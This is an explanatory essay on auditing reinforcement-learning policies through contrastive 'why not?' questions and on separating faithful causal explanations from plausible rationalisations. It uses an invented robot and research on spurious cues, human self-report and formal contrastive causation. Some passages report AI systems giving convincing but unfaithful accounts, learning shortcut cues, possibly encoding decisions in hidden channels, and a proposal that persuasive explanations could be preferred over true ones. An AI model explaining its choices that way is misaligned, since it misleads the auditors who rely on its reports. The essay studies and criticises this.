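# Auditing Learned Policies with "Why Not?" Questions, and Telling Causes from Rationalisations

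## The policy, the question and what counts as a faithful answer

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. Researchers have trained agents to play Go and StarCraft, move robots and control a nuclear fusion reactor. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps what the agent observes to the action it takes. In most modern systems, a neural network stores the policy as a large set of numerical weights, and a person can't tell from reading them why the agent chose a particular action.

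Explainable reinforcement learning is a large field that tries to supply the reasons for a policy's actions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers. Some of the field's methods answer contrastive questions, which ask why an agent did one thing and not another. An auditor, meaning anyone who has to check a trained policy, can use these methods to ask "why not?" about one decision at a time. However, an answer can be sensible, and even true, without being the reason the policy acted.

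### States, rewards and values

At each step the agent is in a state, described by features such as position or speed. It takes an action, receives a reward (a single number, possibly negative) and arrives in a new state. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onwards. Many set-ups shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. With γ = 1 the return is undiscounted, and a reward counts the same whenever it comes. Training aims to find a policy with the highest expected return.

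*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) gives the two standard measures of how good a position is. The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. An agent usually has to estimate these values, so "Q-value" here means the agent's estimate, which may be wrong. In Q-learning, the agent corrects the estimate after every step by moving Q(s, a) a little towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward it just received plus its highest Q-value in the new state, discounted by γ.

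How these estimates affect the action depends on the type of agent. A Deep Q-Network, or DQN, decides by computing a Q-value for every available action and taking the action with the highest. Other agents learn the policy directly. Among these are actor-critic agents, which train an actor, which is the policy, alongside a critic, which estimates value. The critic's estimates guide the actor's training, but the trained actor picks actions without using them. In A3C, a well-known actor-critic algorithm, the actor gives each available action a probability and the critic estimates only V(s), so the agent has no Q-value for the action it took or for the one it did not take.

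### A robot and two corridors

In an invented example, a delivery robot has to carry a drink to the far end of a building by one of two corridors. It gets +10 for the delivery, −1 for each step and −8 for each spill, with no discounting. Corridor A is short but wet, with a 50% chance of one spill. Corridor B is longer and dry.

| | Corridor A (wet) | Corridor B (dry) |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | +10 | +10 |
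| Steps | 4 steps: −4 | 7 steps: −7 |
| Expected cost of spills | 0.5 × −8 = −4 | 0 |
| Expected return | 2 | 3 |

The robot takes B, which is better by one point. But in training, a blue strip on the floor always marked the dry corridor. Avoiding water and following the strip would have earned exactly the same reward in every run, so the reward could not distinguish between them. The network learned to rely on the strip. We can stipulate this because the example is invented, but an auditor would have to discover what a real policy relies on.

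Now someone asks why the robot took B. Like most everyday why-questions, this one leaves out the alternative the speaker has in mind. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research on how people explain things to each other, gives the example "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The answer "because she was hot" explains why she opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would have been a reason for that too. What happened (here, the robot taking B) is called the fact, and the alternative the questioner had in mind (taking A) is called the foil. Miller's review found that people generally want explanations that contrast the two.

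A foil is an alternative outcome. Miller distinguishes it from the "counterfactual" that people use to decide what caused something, which is an alternative to the cause, such as the same corridors without the strip. An auditor needs the foil to specify the question and the counterfactual to check the answer by imagining the situation without the supposed cause.

### A good reason that was not the reason

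Suppose the answer is "because A is wet". This is true, and together with the table it shows that the robot chose well. Miller, following the AI researchers Biran and Cotton, would call it a justification, which explains why a decision is good but need not describe how the system reached it. Here the network was responding to blue paint, so if the blue strip had run along A, the robot would have gone through the water.

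Wetness helps explain how the robot came to follow strips, because spills on wet floors reduced its reward during training. But the auditor asked about this particular choice. If corridor A were dry today and the strip were still there, the robot would still take B, even though A would then be worth 6.

Philosophers drew the same distinction for human action long before anyone applied it to software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates reasons that favour an action from reasons for which someone acts. In its example, the reduction in child obesity is a reason that favours a tax on sugary drinks, but a corrupt finance minister may introduce the tax to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The entry also allows for reasons that explain an action without favouring it or having motivated anybody. The blue strip fits best here, because it explains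 the robot's turn without implying that the robot deliberated. Donald Davidson's 1963 essay on the subject, quoted at length in Speaks (2004), *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, says that a person can have a reason for an action and perform it, "and yet this reason not be the reason why he did it". For Davidson, a reason must cause the action to be the reason why the person did it.

Trained agents do learn to rely on cues like the blue strip. In the video game Pong, two paddles return a ball, and the game moves the computer opponent's paddle to follow the ball, so their heights match almost perfectly. As *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) recounts, agents learn to use the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues uncovered this habit in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024).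 Their agents scored highly, and importance maps, which shade the parts of the screen that matter to the network, suggested sensible reasons for each move. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but left it in play, the agents could no longer catch the ball.

In a newer case, *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model agent on 500 factual questions, for which a web search helps, and 500 mathematics problems, for which running code helps. They attached an irrelevant tag, made to look like a label from a web index, to every factual question. When they later put the tag on school mathematics problems, the rate of web searches was 40.1%, compared with 0.9% without the tag. Accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it, so checking only the final answers would have revealed little of the problem. Tags that hinted at code, attached to the mathematics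 problems in training, produced hardly any needless use of code on factual questions. Yang and colleagues connect this difference with the agent's progress during training, when it got much better at the factual questions but barely improved at the mathematics. Because the datasets were small and purpose-built, with planted cues, the results show that the failure can happen but provide little evidence of how often it happens in deployed systems.

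### Faithful and merely plausible

The explanation "because A is wet" lacks what is usually called faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece about language-processing models, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. It can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They argue that if the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, this may be the worst possible outcome.

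So asking people whether an answer looks right cannot establish that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a person who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need it explained. Measuring whether people perform better with explanations does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights do not reflect how the model works.

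"Reasoning process" is a loose phrase to use in a definition. A second paper by Jacovi and Goldberg, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), redefines faithfulness as accurately attributing causality to the model, which is more useful to an auditor. A faithful answer names what produced the policy's choice, so that changing it would change the choice in the way the answer implies. "Because the strip runs along B" meets this definition. Under this definition, an auditor can test an explanation by comparing its predictions with the model's behaviour under intervention. That comparison can refute the explanation, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) insists any check must be able to do.

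Even a causally accurate answer can lead people to draw false conclusions. The second paper examines text classifiers built in two stages, where one component selects some words and another classifies the text from those words alone. But the first component could decide the class itself and signal it through the positions of the words it selects, for example by choosing early words for one class and late words for another. To see whether the positions carried this information, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate program to guess the classifier's decision from them alone. For one classifier of film reviews, the program guessed right 69% of the time, against 50% by chance. Jacovi and Goldberg note that the design allowed the classifier to use this signal, but that the result does not prove it did.

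Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation is simpler than the thing it explains, so the two will differ on some inputs, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a strictly faithful explanation "will likely never be found". They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which tasks and over which range of inputs. If the robot's network relied on the strip nearly everywhere but reacted to puddles in bright light, "because of the strip" would be a faithful answer in most of the building but a poor one near the windows.

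### Two meanings of "post hoc"

People who distrust explanations of neural networks often dismiss them as "post hoc", a phrase that covers two different complaints. In machine learning, it mostly refers to timing. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, contrasts post-hoc explanation with transparency, where people can understand the model itself. Saulières uses the term for explanations that come after the learning phase. In psychology, the phrase suggests that the explanation is made up. In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2020) says that rationalisation starts from an action already performed and "concocts the beliefs or desires that would have made it rational". One of Cushman's examples is an infant who backs away from a drop by pure instinct and then concludes that heights are dangerous. The conclusion is true and useful, but it did not cause the infant to back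 away.

An answer computed after the fact can still be correct. An experimenter who moves the strip after training and watches the robot follow it is using a post-hoc method and gets the right answer. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a 2021 survey, acknowledges the frequent criticism that such methods give false explanations, but notes their value in legal proceedings, where someone may need to explain a model retroactively. An answer given before the action can also be a rationalisation. A robot that displayed "A is wet" before it moved off would be giving one if the display had no influence on its wheels. Jacovi and Goldberg likewise treat the claim that a model is interpretable by construction as one that needs testing.

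### What an answer can be true of

An answer to "why B rather than A?" can be true of the world, of the agent's estimates, or of the cause of the choice. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) make a closely similar division between an agent's outcomes, predictions of those outcomes, and behaviour. They argue that earlier work often confused the three and so produced misleading explanations. In their example, a self-driving car reaches a junction where a road sign gives the direction and distance to its destination. The car follows the direction and turns right. A left turn would have led there by a route of the same length, so the sign's direction explains the turn but does not affect the distance travelled. The car ignores the distance on the sign, but that distance would still help someone predict how long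 the trip will take.

They then compare two cars that both turn right whenever the whole sign is visible, so watching them at an ordinary junction would not tell them apart. The first car uses only the direction, while the second turns right if it sees either the direction or the distance. When only the direction is hidden, the first car picks a turn at random and the second still turns right. Beechey and colleagues divide the credit using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages how much each piece of information adds over every order in which the pieces could arrive. Seeing the full sign raises either car's probability of turning right from 0.5 to 1. The method attributes all of that 0.5 increase to the direction for the first car, and 0.25 each to direction and distance for the second.

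In the robot's case, "A is wet, and worth 2 against 3" is true of the world. "The robot's estimate for B was higher" may be true of its estimates, but how useful that is to the auditor depends on the kind of agent. If the robot acts on its highest Q-value, the higher estimate produced the choice, but the auditor still has to find out what raised it, which was the strip. If the robot is an actor-critic agent, its critic might give corridor A a lower value because of the water while its actor follows the blue line. The estimates would then favour B for a good reason that had no influence on where the robot went.

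## What people ask, and what research on human explanation can vouch for

Miller wrote his review because he thought AI researchers were relying on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. He argued that the experts who understand a system best are poor judges of what will help everyone else. He surveyed over 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and kept to everyday explanation, where one person tells another why a particular thing happened. This research is good evidence about which questions people ask and which answers satisfy them. It is much less useful to an auditor deciding whether an answer is faithful, and some of it suggests that people often misstate the causes of their own choices.

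### Four findings about everyday explanation

Miller's best-known finding is that explanations contrast a fact with a foil. In one experiment he describes, Chin-Parker and Cantelon asked some participants to describe robots and others to explain why the robots belonged to a particular category. The describers mentioned more features overall, while the explainers concentrated on features that distinguished one category from another.

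People also rarely give or expect all the causes of an event, and which ones they pick depends on more than how much each contributed. Kahneman and Tversky gave participants a short story about a Mr Jones, who dies when a lorry hits his car. By a later count, the story contains more than 20 events and 30 causes. In one version Mr Jones drives home by an unusual route, and in another he takes his normal route but leaves early. Participants who completed an "if only" sentence on behalf of his family tended to undo the unusual route or the early departure, whichever their version contained. Those who took the side of the lorry driver's family more often undid something the driver had done. Breaking a rule also matters. In a story by Samland and Waldmann, a professor and an assistant each take a pen, which leaves none, but only the assistant had permission. Participants rated the professor's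 part in causing the shortage more than three times as strong as the assistant's. The psychologist Denis Hilton suggests that in such cases people take "cause" to mean something like "responsible".

The third finding is that quoting probabilities seldom improves an explanation. A student who asks why she got 50% in an exam won't be satisfied to hear that most students got about 50%. People also like simple explanations more than the probabilities justify. Lombrozo described a patient whose symptoms could come from one disease or several. Participants leaned towards the single disease even when her figures showed that the combination was more likely, and switched only when it was much more likely.

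Finally, explanations are social, because people fit them to what the listener already knows. Slugoski and colleagues gave participants a police report about George, charged with assault after a school fight, and asked them to explain the assault to someone else. Participants who thought the listener already knew about George's character talked about the circumstances of the fight, while those who thought the listener knew the circumstances talked about his character. Irrelevant details can also weaken the effect of relevant ones. Tetlock and Boettger found that people predicted high marks for a student who studied 31 hours a week, but made less extreme predictions when they also read irrelevant facts about him. A tool that lists every input to a policy could lead its users to give too little weight to the one input that mattered.

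### The alternative people leave unsaid

The question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" has many possible foils. The speaker may wonder why she didn't leave it closed, why she didn't turn on the air conditioning, why she opened the door rather than the window, or why Elizabeth, rather than Michael, opened it. Assuming that the speaker means "rather than not opening it" doesn't help because, as the philosopher Peter Lipton pointed out, a full answer would then have to list all the causes of her opening the door.

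Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, don't think every why-question has a hidden foil. In their view, people sometimes ask out of curiosity about how a fact fits into the world, and then they want an unbroken chain of causes. They think people typically ask contrastive questions when something unexpected has happened. Most of an auditor's questions about a policy would be of this second kind.

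The word "why" has another ambiguity, which Daniel Dennett described as the difference between "how come?" and "what for?" Planets are round because of physics, not for a purpose, whereas ball bearings are round because their designers needed them to be. For the delivery robot, a "what for?" answer would be about avoiding spills, and a "how come?" answer would be about the blue strip. An auditor who wants to know what produced the turn is asking "how come?" but may easily get an answer to "what for?"

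Miller reports that Lim and Dey found "why not?" questions to be common in a series of user studies of context-aware applications, which adjust to circumstances such as the user's location. This is evidence that users want to ask contrastive questions of software, but it has no bearing on whether a system's answers would be correct.

Someone who hears a bare "why?" has to guess the foil. *Why Someone Asked ‘Why’* describes experiments that Besch and Gerstenberg ran at Stanford in 2026 on how people make this guess. It begins with the bank robber Willie Sutton, who was asked why he robbed banks and famously answered, because that was where the money was. He had explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed anything at all.

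Besch and Gerstenberg divided 200 people into four groups and gave everyone the same 15 short scenarios. In one scenario, only Frank wants cooler air, the air conditioning works better than opening the window, and it is hotter outside than inside. Then Sally opens the window, and someone asks why. One group chose what the questioner meant: why Sally rather than Frank, why she didn't leave the window closed, or why she didn't turn on the air conditioning. The other three groups never saw the question. One chose which event could happen next, another chose which alternative was closest to what happened, and the third chose what could have happened instead.

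The chosen foils correlated most strongly with answers about what could have happened instead (0.82), followed by closeness (0.62) and prior expectations (0.58). In a second analysis, prior expectations predicted people's choices of foil less well than treating the three options as equally likely. Besch and Gerstenberg think this is because learning what happened changes the listener's view of the scene. Once listeners learn that Sally opened the window, they may infer that she is hot too, or is doing Frank a favour, and then the obvious alternative is that she would have turned on the air conditioning.

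A why-question gives the listener evidence about what the asker expected, and people use it. However, the scenarios had no real questioner, so the study shows how listeners guess but not how often they guess right. The participants also chose from three ready-made options and read the questions as text, without tone of voice or stress.

Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same task to four language models, which newer ones have since overtaken. Llama 3.1 70B's most common choice matched the most common human choice in 12 of the 15 scenarios, GPT-5.2's matched in 10, and those of two much smaller models matched in 6 and 5. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people using chatbots may need to state the foil. This also makes sense for anyone questioning a policy, because a system that assumes the wrong foil can give a true answer to a different question from the one the person asked.

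### Why naming the alternative helps

When a question states a foil, the explainer only has to find a causal difference between the fact and the foil, and can give a complete answer without knowing all the causes of the fact. Miller illustrates this with an imaginary program that classifies arthropods by their legs, eyes, wings and stings. If someone asks why it labelled an image "beetle" rather than "spider", it is enough to say that the animal has six legs. That settles the choice between these two labels, even though flies and bees also have six legs.

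The foil also shows what the asker doesn't understand. Someone who asks why the robot didn't take corridor A probably expected it to take the shorter route, and an answer can start from that expectation. Miller complains that most of the AI systems he looked at wasted this advantage, because they explained the fact and the foil separately and left the asker to work out the difference.

In the robot's case, the contrast rules out the +10 for delivery, which the robot would get in either corridor. But it doesn't show whether the water or the blue strip is the reason, because each is in only one corridor. If the person building the explanation tool never thought of the strip, the contrast will leave the water as the only explanation.

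### Good answers and true ones

Miller holds that a good explanation must be true, or at least likely, but that this isn't sufficient. He writes that much work in explainable AI stops at finding causes, and that this is often the least difficult step, since people already understand the causes and can get them from the underlying model. He also says that an agent explaining its own decision is certain of the causes, so it doesn't have to infer them.

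This is reasonable for a planning program that stores its goals and rules explicitly, but not for a policy stored as millions of weights. The robot's network has no entry for the rule "follow the blue strip", so finding the cause is most of the difficulty.

Elsewhere in the review, Miller notes that it can be hard to extract a cause from the algorithm that made a decision. He suggests giving the agent a "model of self", a more abstract and possibly approximate model of its own decision-making, used only to produce explanations. This could make answers much easier to understand, but also wrong in a way that is hard to notice. Suppose the robot's model of self includes the length and wetness of each corridor but nothing about paint. The robot would answer "because A is wet", and the model would predict its choices perfectly in any building where the strip always marks the dry corridor.

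Miller also discusses explanations meant to persuade. If the aim is to build trust, he writes, convincing someone that a decision was right could sometimes matter more than telling them its true cause. He adds that it "may be better to give a less likely explanation that is more convincing" if we want the person to act positively. He acknowledges that the explainer and the listener then have different goals. An auditor is the listener here, so a system designed this way would work against the audit.

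Psychologists call the everyday practice of explaining behaviour by beliefs, desires, intentions and the like "folk psychology". People predict each other quite well this way, but these concepts may not be what causes human behaviour. Miller writes that folk psychology "describes how we think we think" rather than how we actually think.

### How well people explain their own choices

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) presents evidence that people often can't reliably report the causes of their own choices. Human explanation may therefore be a better model for clear answers than for faithful ones. In one of their studies, researchers posing as consumer surveyors laid out four pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one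 on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had any effect.

In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered prompts such as "name a detergent". Students who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such pairs, the average share giving the expected word rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

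Nisbett and Wilson also discuss a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, who hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third said that the moving cord had helped them, even after persistent questioning. Some people had earlier seen a weight twirling on a cord, a hint that Maier had shown to be useless. All of them said that this hint had helped and the moving cord had not.

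According to Nisbett and Wilson, people asked why they did something judge what would plausibly cause such behaviour, rather than recalling the process. They use theories they share with everyone around them, and this can feel like introspection. On this account, outsiders should give much the same answers. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having women read the file of an applicant for a counselling job. The researchers varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women judged the applicant and then reported how each detail had influenced them. Observers who never saw the file guessed how such details would affect their own judgements.

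| Judgement of the applicant | Correlation between participants' reports and observers' guesses | Correlation between participants' reports and the real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| How likeable she was | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The participants were very accurate about what had shaped their judgement of the applicant's intelligence, but so were the observers, whose guesses correlated at 0.98 with the real effects. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a correct report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. This standard is useful for policies too. Anyone who had seen the table of costs for the two corridors could have said "because A is wet" without examining the robot. The auditor learns something about the policy when an answer correctly predicts behaviour that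 a sensible bystander would get wrong, such as the robot driving through water to follow the strip.

Critics replied that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and that several of the studies used the wrong statistical tests. When the critics reanalysed the job-applicant experiment, they found clear evidence that participants had some access to the causes of their judgements. Other psychologists have defended verbal reports as useful data when researchers combine them with other measurements.

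Nisbett and Wilson had already conceded that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about which factors would matter proved no better than the participants' reports. They also conceded that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that others may have been right that something else mattered more to them. They expected people to report a cause accurately when it is both noticeable and plausible. Paint on the floor meets only the first condition, because it isn't a plausible reason to prefer a corridor.

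Choice-blindness experiments avoid much of this dispute, because the researchers don't need to know what caused the choice. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of faces and asked them to choose the more attractive. The faces were photographs of women that an independent group had found equally attractive, according to Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion*. In some trials, the researchers secretly gave participants the face they had rejected. Participants failed to notice conspicuous switches and gave reasons for choosing a face they hadn't chosen, so those can't have been the real reasons for their choice.

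Participants might have noticed the switch but been too embarrassed to mention it, though Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled this out. They might also have had only a weak preference between two equally attractive faces. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, tried the experiment with jam and tea, secretly switching the containers before participants took a second taste or sniff and explained their choice. Participants detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even with pairs as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam.

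A later experiment produced the opposite mistake. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found that people very confidently rejected outcomes they had wanted if they had reached them through the wrong action. So people do keep track of something when they choose, but the movement they made can override their memory of what they wanted.

Choice blindness experiments can prove that a reason was invented only in the cases where the choice was switched. The reasons people give for choices they really made could still be genuine. But in the experiment with faces, the researchers found no difference between the two sets of reasons in emotion, detail or confidence. A listener could not have used those qualities to identify the invented reasons, though the same qualities make an explanation convincing.

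### Reading intentions into an answer

Listeners add their own assumptions. In 1944, Heider and Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving around a screen. Viewers described the shapes as having intentions, emotions and personalities. Miller expects people to treat artificial agents similarly, and to want the agents' behaviour explained in the terms people use to explain one another's.

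The wording of an answer can encourage this. Malle and colleagues compared "She went back in because the key is in the house" with "She went back in because she thinks the key is in the house". The shorter version suggests that the speaker agrees with her about the key, while the other leaves this open. "Because A is wet" has the shorter form, so it can lead the listener to believe both that A is wet, which is true, and that the robot avoided A for that reason, which is false.

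Jacovi and Goldberg apply this to explanations of AI models in their paper on social attribution. They argue that people read human-like intent into an explanation, and that the explanation will mislead them if the process they imagine differs from the real one. For example, someone who sees the words the film-review classifier selected will assume that it chose them as evidence before making its decision.

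The same could happen with the faithful answer about the robot. A listener who is told that the robot took B "because of the strip" might suppose that it knows the strip marks dry floors. They might then expect it to ignore a strip that runs through a puddle, when in fact it would follow the strip into the water.

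## Stating the question: the fact, the alternative and the scope

The question "Why didn't the robot take the short corridor?" is too vague for anyone to check an answer to it. It could refer to taking one step into corridor A or going all the way through, and to today's trip or the robot's general habit. It also doesn't specify whether the answer should be about the floor, the expected reward or the training. An auditor has to decide these things first, because each of them affects which answers are correct.

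### What counts as a difference

In *Causal Explanation*, David Lewis asks why he visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington. He answers that Monash University, in Melbourne, invited him. He also likes places with good friends and plenty of trains, which helped bring him to Melbourne but would equally have helped bring him to the other places. So for Lewis, a good answer names something that helped cause the fact but would not have helped cause the foil (the alternative) if that had happened instead.

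Peter Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, found a case that this test gets wrong. Suppose Oxford had invited Lewis too. The Monash invitation would still pass the test, because it helped bring him to Melbourne and would not have helped bring him to Oxford. But it would no longer explain why he went to one rather than the other. Lipton's alternative is the Difference Condition, which Lavelle, Botterill and Lock (2012) quote in full in *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem*. To explain why P happened rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P and show that nothing corresponding to it occurred in the case of Q. The Monash invitation meets this condition in the original story, because Oxford did not invite Lewis.

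The two tests can also give different results for the robot. Suppose blue strips ran along both corridors and the robot still took B. "Because of the strip along B" could pass Lewis's test, since that strip would not have helped cause a trip through A. It fails Lipton's test because A had a strip as well, so the auditor would have to look for some other difference.

Lipton admitted that he had no principled account of which absences "correspond". For example, Cambridge didn't invite Lewis either, but that doesn't help to explain why he went to Melbourne rather than Oxford. In an example from Lavelle and colleagues, milk goes off because Clover, who had it out, forgot to put it back in the fridge. The Queen didn't put it back either, but nobody would mention that when explaining why the milk went off. They argue that the context of the question settles which absences matter. This works well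 among people, who share expectations about milk and fridges. It works less well for a neural network, which may respond to something that nobody would think of as missing from corridor A.

### Whether "rather than" only means "and not"

In 1988 the philosopher Dennis Temple argued that the contrastive question "why P rather than Q?" just means "why P and not Q?" On this view, as Gijsbers (2017) presents it in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation*, we answer by explaining why P happened and why Q didn't, and combining the two explanations.

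Lipton replied that a contrast can be easier to explain than the fact alone. He once went to see the play *Jumpers* when *Candide* was also on. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he went out at all. If Temple were right, the preference would have to explain both. John Carroll, who sides with Temple, answered that it does explain why Lipton saw *Jumpers*. Gijsbers finds this hard to believe, and imagines a man who keeps sticking a knife into his hand and says that putting his hand in a fire would hurt more. That may explain why he chose the knife over the fire, but hardly why he is stabbing himself.

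Temple's side has a better defence, which Gijsbers takes from the philosopher Hitchcock and which interprets the question as "why P, given that either P or Q happened?" This avoids a special kind of explanation, but only by accepting Lipton's point that the answer can take something for granted. *Explanation and determination* (Gijsbers 2011) presents the same point as a decisive argument against Temple. By 2017 Gijsbers thought the remaining disagreement was only about how to use the word "explanation", since contrastive answers are fragments of a full explanation that nobody could give.

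In practice, Lipton's point means that someone answering "Why B rather than A?" can assume that the robot was going to take one of the two corridors. An auditor who also wants to know why it set off at all needs to ask a separate question.

### Contrasts within a case, between cases and over time

*Contrastive explanation* (Miller, 2021) adopts three kinds of contrast from Van Bouwel and Weber. All three apply to policies if we count a state as an "object" in the second row. The third row compares checkpoints, which are copies of a policy saved at different points in training.

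| Contrast | General form | Question about the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Within one object | Why does *a* have property P rather than Q? | Why did it take corridor B rather than A? |
| Between objects | Why does *a* have P, while *b* has Q? | Why did it take the dry corridor on this floor, but the wet one upstairs? |
| Over time | Why does *a* have P at one time, but Q at another? | Why does the final policy take B, when an early checkpoint took A? |

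The choice of contrast can change the answer. In an example Lipton discusses, an Indian peasant blames a famine on drought, while a World Health Organization official blames the government for not storing enough food. The drought explains why the famine came this year rather than in other years, and the lack of stores explains why it struck India rather than other countries that also had a drought. Lipton's point is that a comparison holds fixed everything the two sides share, including what the asker doesn't know about.

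Comparing two states is especially useful for catching rationalisations. In a 2011 thesis, Gijsbers points out that such a question is two questions, which one generalisation has to answer. Suppose that upstairs the strip runs along the wet corridor. "It avoids water" fits what the robot did on this floor but not upstairs, whereas "it follows the strip" fits both. Miller mentions a study in which some intensive-care clinicians wanted a diagnostic system to offer this kind of comparison, with past patients who had similar symptoms but not necessarily the same diagnosis. In 2021 he knew of no work in explainable AI that addressed such questions.

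The comparison state has to be one the policy actually encounters. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) warn in *BXRL* that a policy can develop arbitrary, even nonsensical, responses to situations it never visits.

Rachum and colleagues also give a real example of change over time. They trained an agent to drive on a simulated motorway, with rewards for speed and for keeping right, and a penalty for crashing. Over the first 4 million steps, its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.85 as it learned to slow down and keep to the right-hand lane. After that it sped up and crashed more often. They explain that the extra reward for speed outweighed the penalties for the extra crashes. This is a good answer to why the later policy crashes more than the earlier one, but an auditor still wouldn't know what the agent was reacting to when it pulled out into another car.

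### Miller's definition

Miller used structural causal models to define the Difference Condition formally. Such a model is a set of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of the others. Values set outside the model make up the context. A model M with a context u is called a situation, and (M, u) ⊨ φ means that φ is true in that situation.

This gives two forms of question. A counterfactual question has a foil ψ that could not have been true together with the fact φ:

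Why (M, u) ⊨ φ rather than ψ?

A bi-factual question compares two things that both happened:

Why (M, u) ⊨ φ but (M′, u′) ⊨ ψ?

Contrasts within one object lead to counterfactual questions, and other contrasts lead to bi-factual ones. Two states of the same policy involve the same model in different contexts, while two checkpoints are different models that may face the same context.

Miller builds on Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause. Roughly, X = x is an actual cause of φ if X = x and φ are both true, φ would have been false with a different value of X (perhaps with some other variables held at their actual values), and X includes nothing unnecessary. A partial cause is any part of an actual cause, or all of it. A contrastive cause is a pair ⟨X = x, X = y⟩, where x gives the actual values of the variables in X and y gives the values the foil would have needed. For a counterfactual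 question, the pair has to meet five conditions. In the table, V is the set of variables in the model, and M[W←w] is the model after an intervention sets the variables W to the values w.

| | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| CC1 | X = x is a partial cause of φ under (M, u) | The actual values helped to cause the fact |
| CC2 | (M, u) ⊨ ¬ψ | The foil did not happen |
| CC3 | For some non-empty W ⊆ V and some w, X = y is a partial cause of ψ under (M[W←w], u) | In some altered situation that the model allows, the other values would help to cause the foil |
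| CC4 | (X = x) ∩ (X = y) = ∅ | Every value differs between the two sides |
| CC5 | X is maximal | No larger set of variables meets CC1 to CC4 |

CC4 is the Difference Condition. (Miller's paper prints u′ in CC2, but a later proof relies on u.)

Miller applies the definition to his imaginary arthropod classifier, asking why it labelled an image "bee" rather than "fly". The classifier's table gives both animals six legs and five compound eyes, but a bee has a stinger and four wings, while a fly has no stinger and two wings. The contrastive causes are therefore ⟨stinger, no stinger⟩ and ⟨four wings, two wings⟩. Having six legs helped cause the label "bee", but CC4 excludes it because a fly has six legs too. Miller also uses the example against Temple, arguing that someone who knew only the number of wings could correctly explain why the label was "bee" rather than "fly" without being able to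 explain why it was "bee".

To check this answer, an auditor would need to change the stinger and the wings together, which fits a theorem of Miller's about changing all the compatible contrastive causes at once. The classifier labels anything that isn't in its table "unknown", so removing only the stinger or changing only the wings would give "unknown" and not "fly". An auditor who tried the changes one at a time would see the fact disappear but would never see the foil.

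For the robot, let T be the corridor with the strip, D the dry corridor and C the corridor the robot takes. The network follows the strip, so the equation for the choice is C = T, and D has no effect on it. Today T and D are both B, so the robot takes B. The pair ⟨T = B, T = A⟩ meets all five conditions:

- CC1: the strip's position helped to cause the choice, because moving the strip to A would change it.
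- CC2: the robot did not take A.
- CC3: with the strip in A, its position would cause the robot to take A.
- CC4: the two positions are different.
- CC5: D can't be added, because it played no part in causing the choice.

The answer is that the strip runs along B and not along A. If the auditor had instead assumed that the robot avoids water and had written C = D, the same conditions would give ⟨D = B, D = A⟩, or "because B is the dry one". That answer would be a rationalisation, even though the reasoning would be just as valid.

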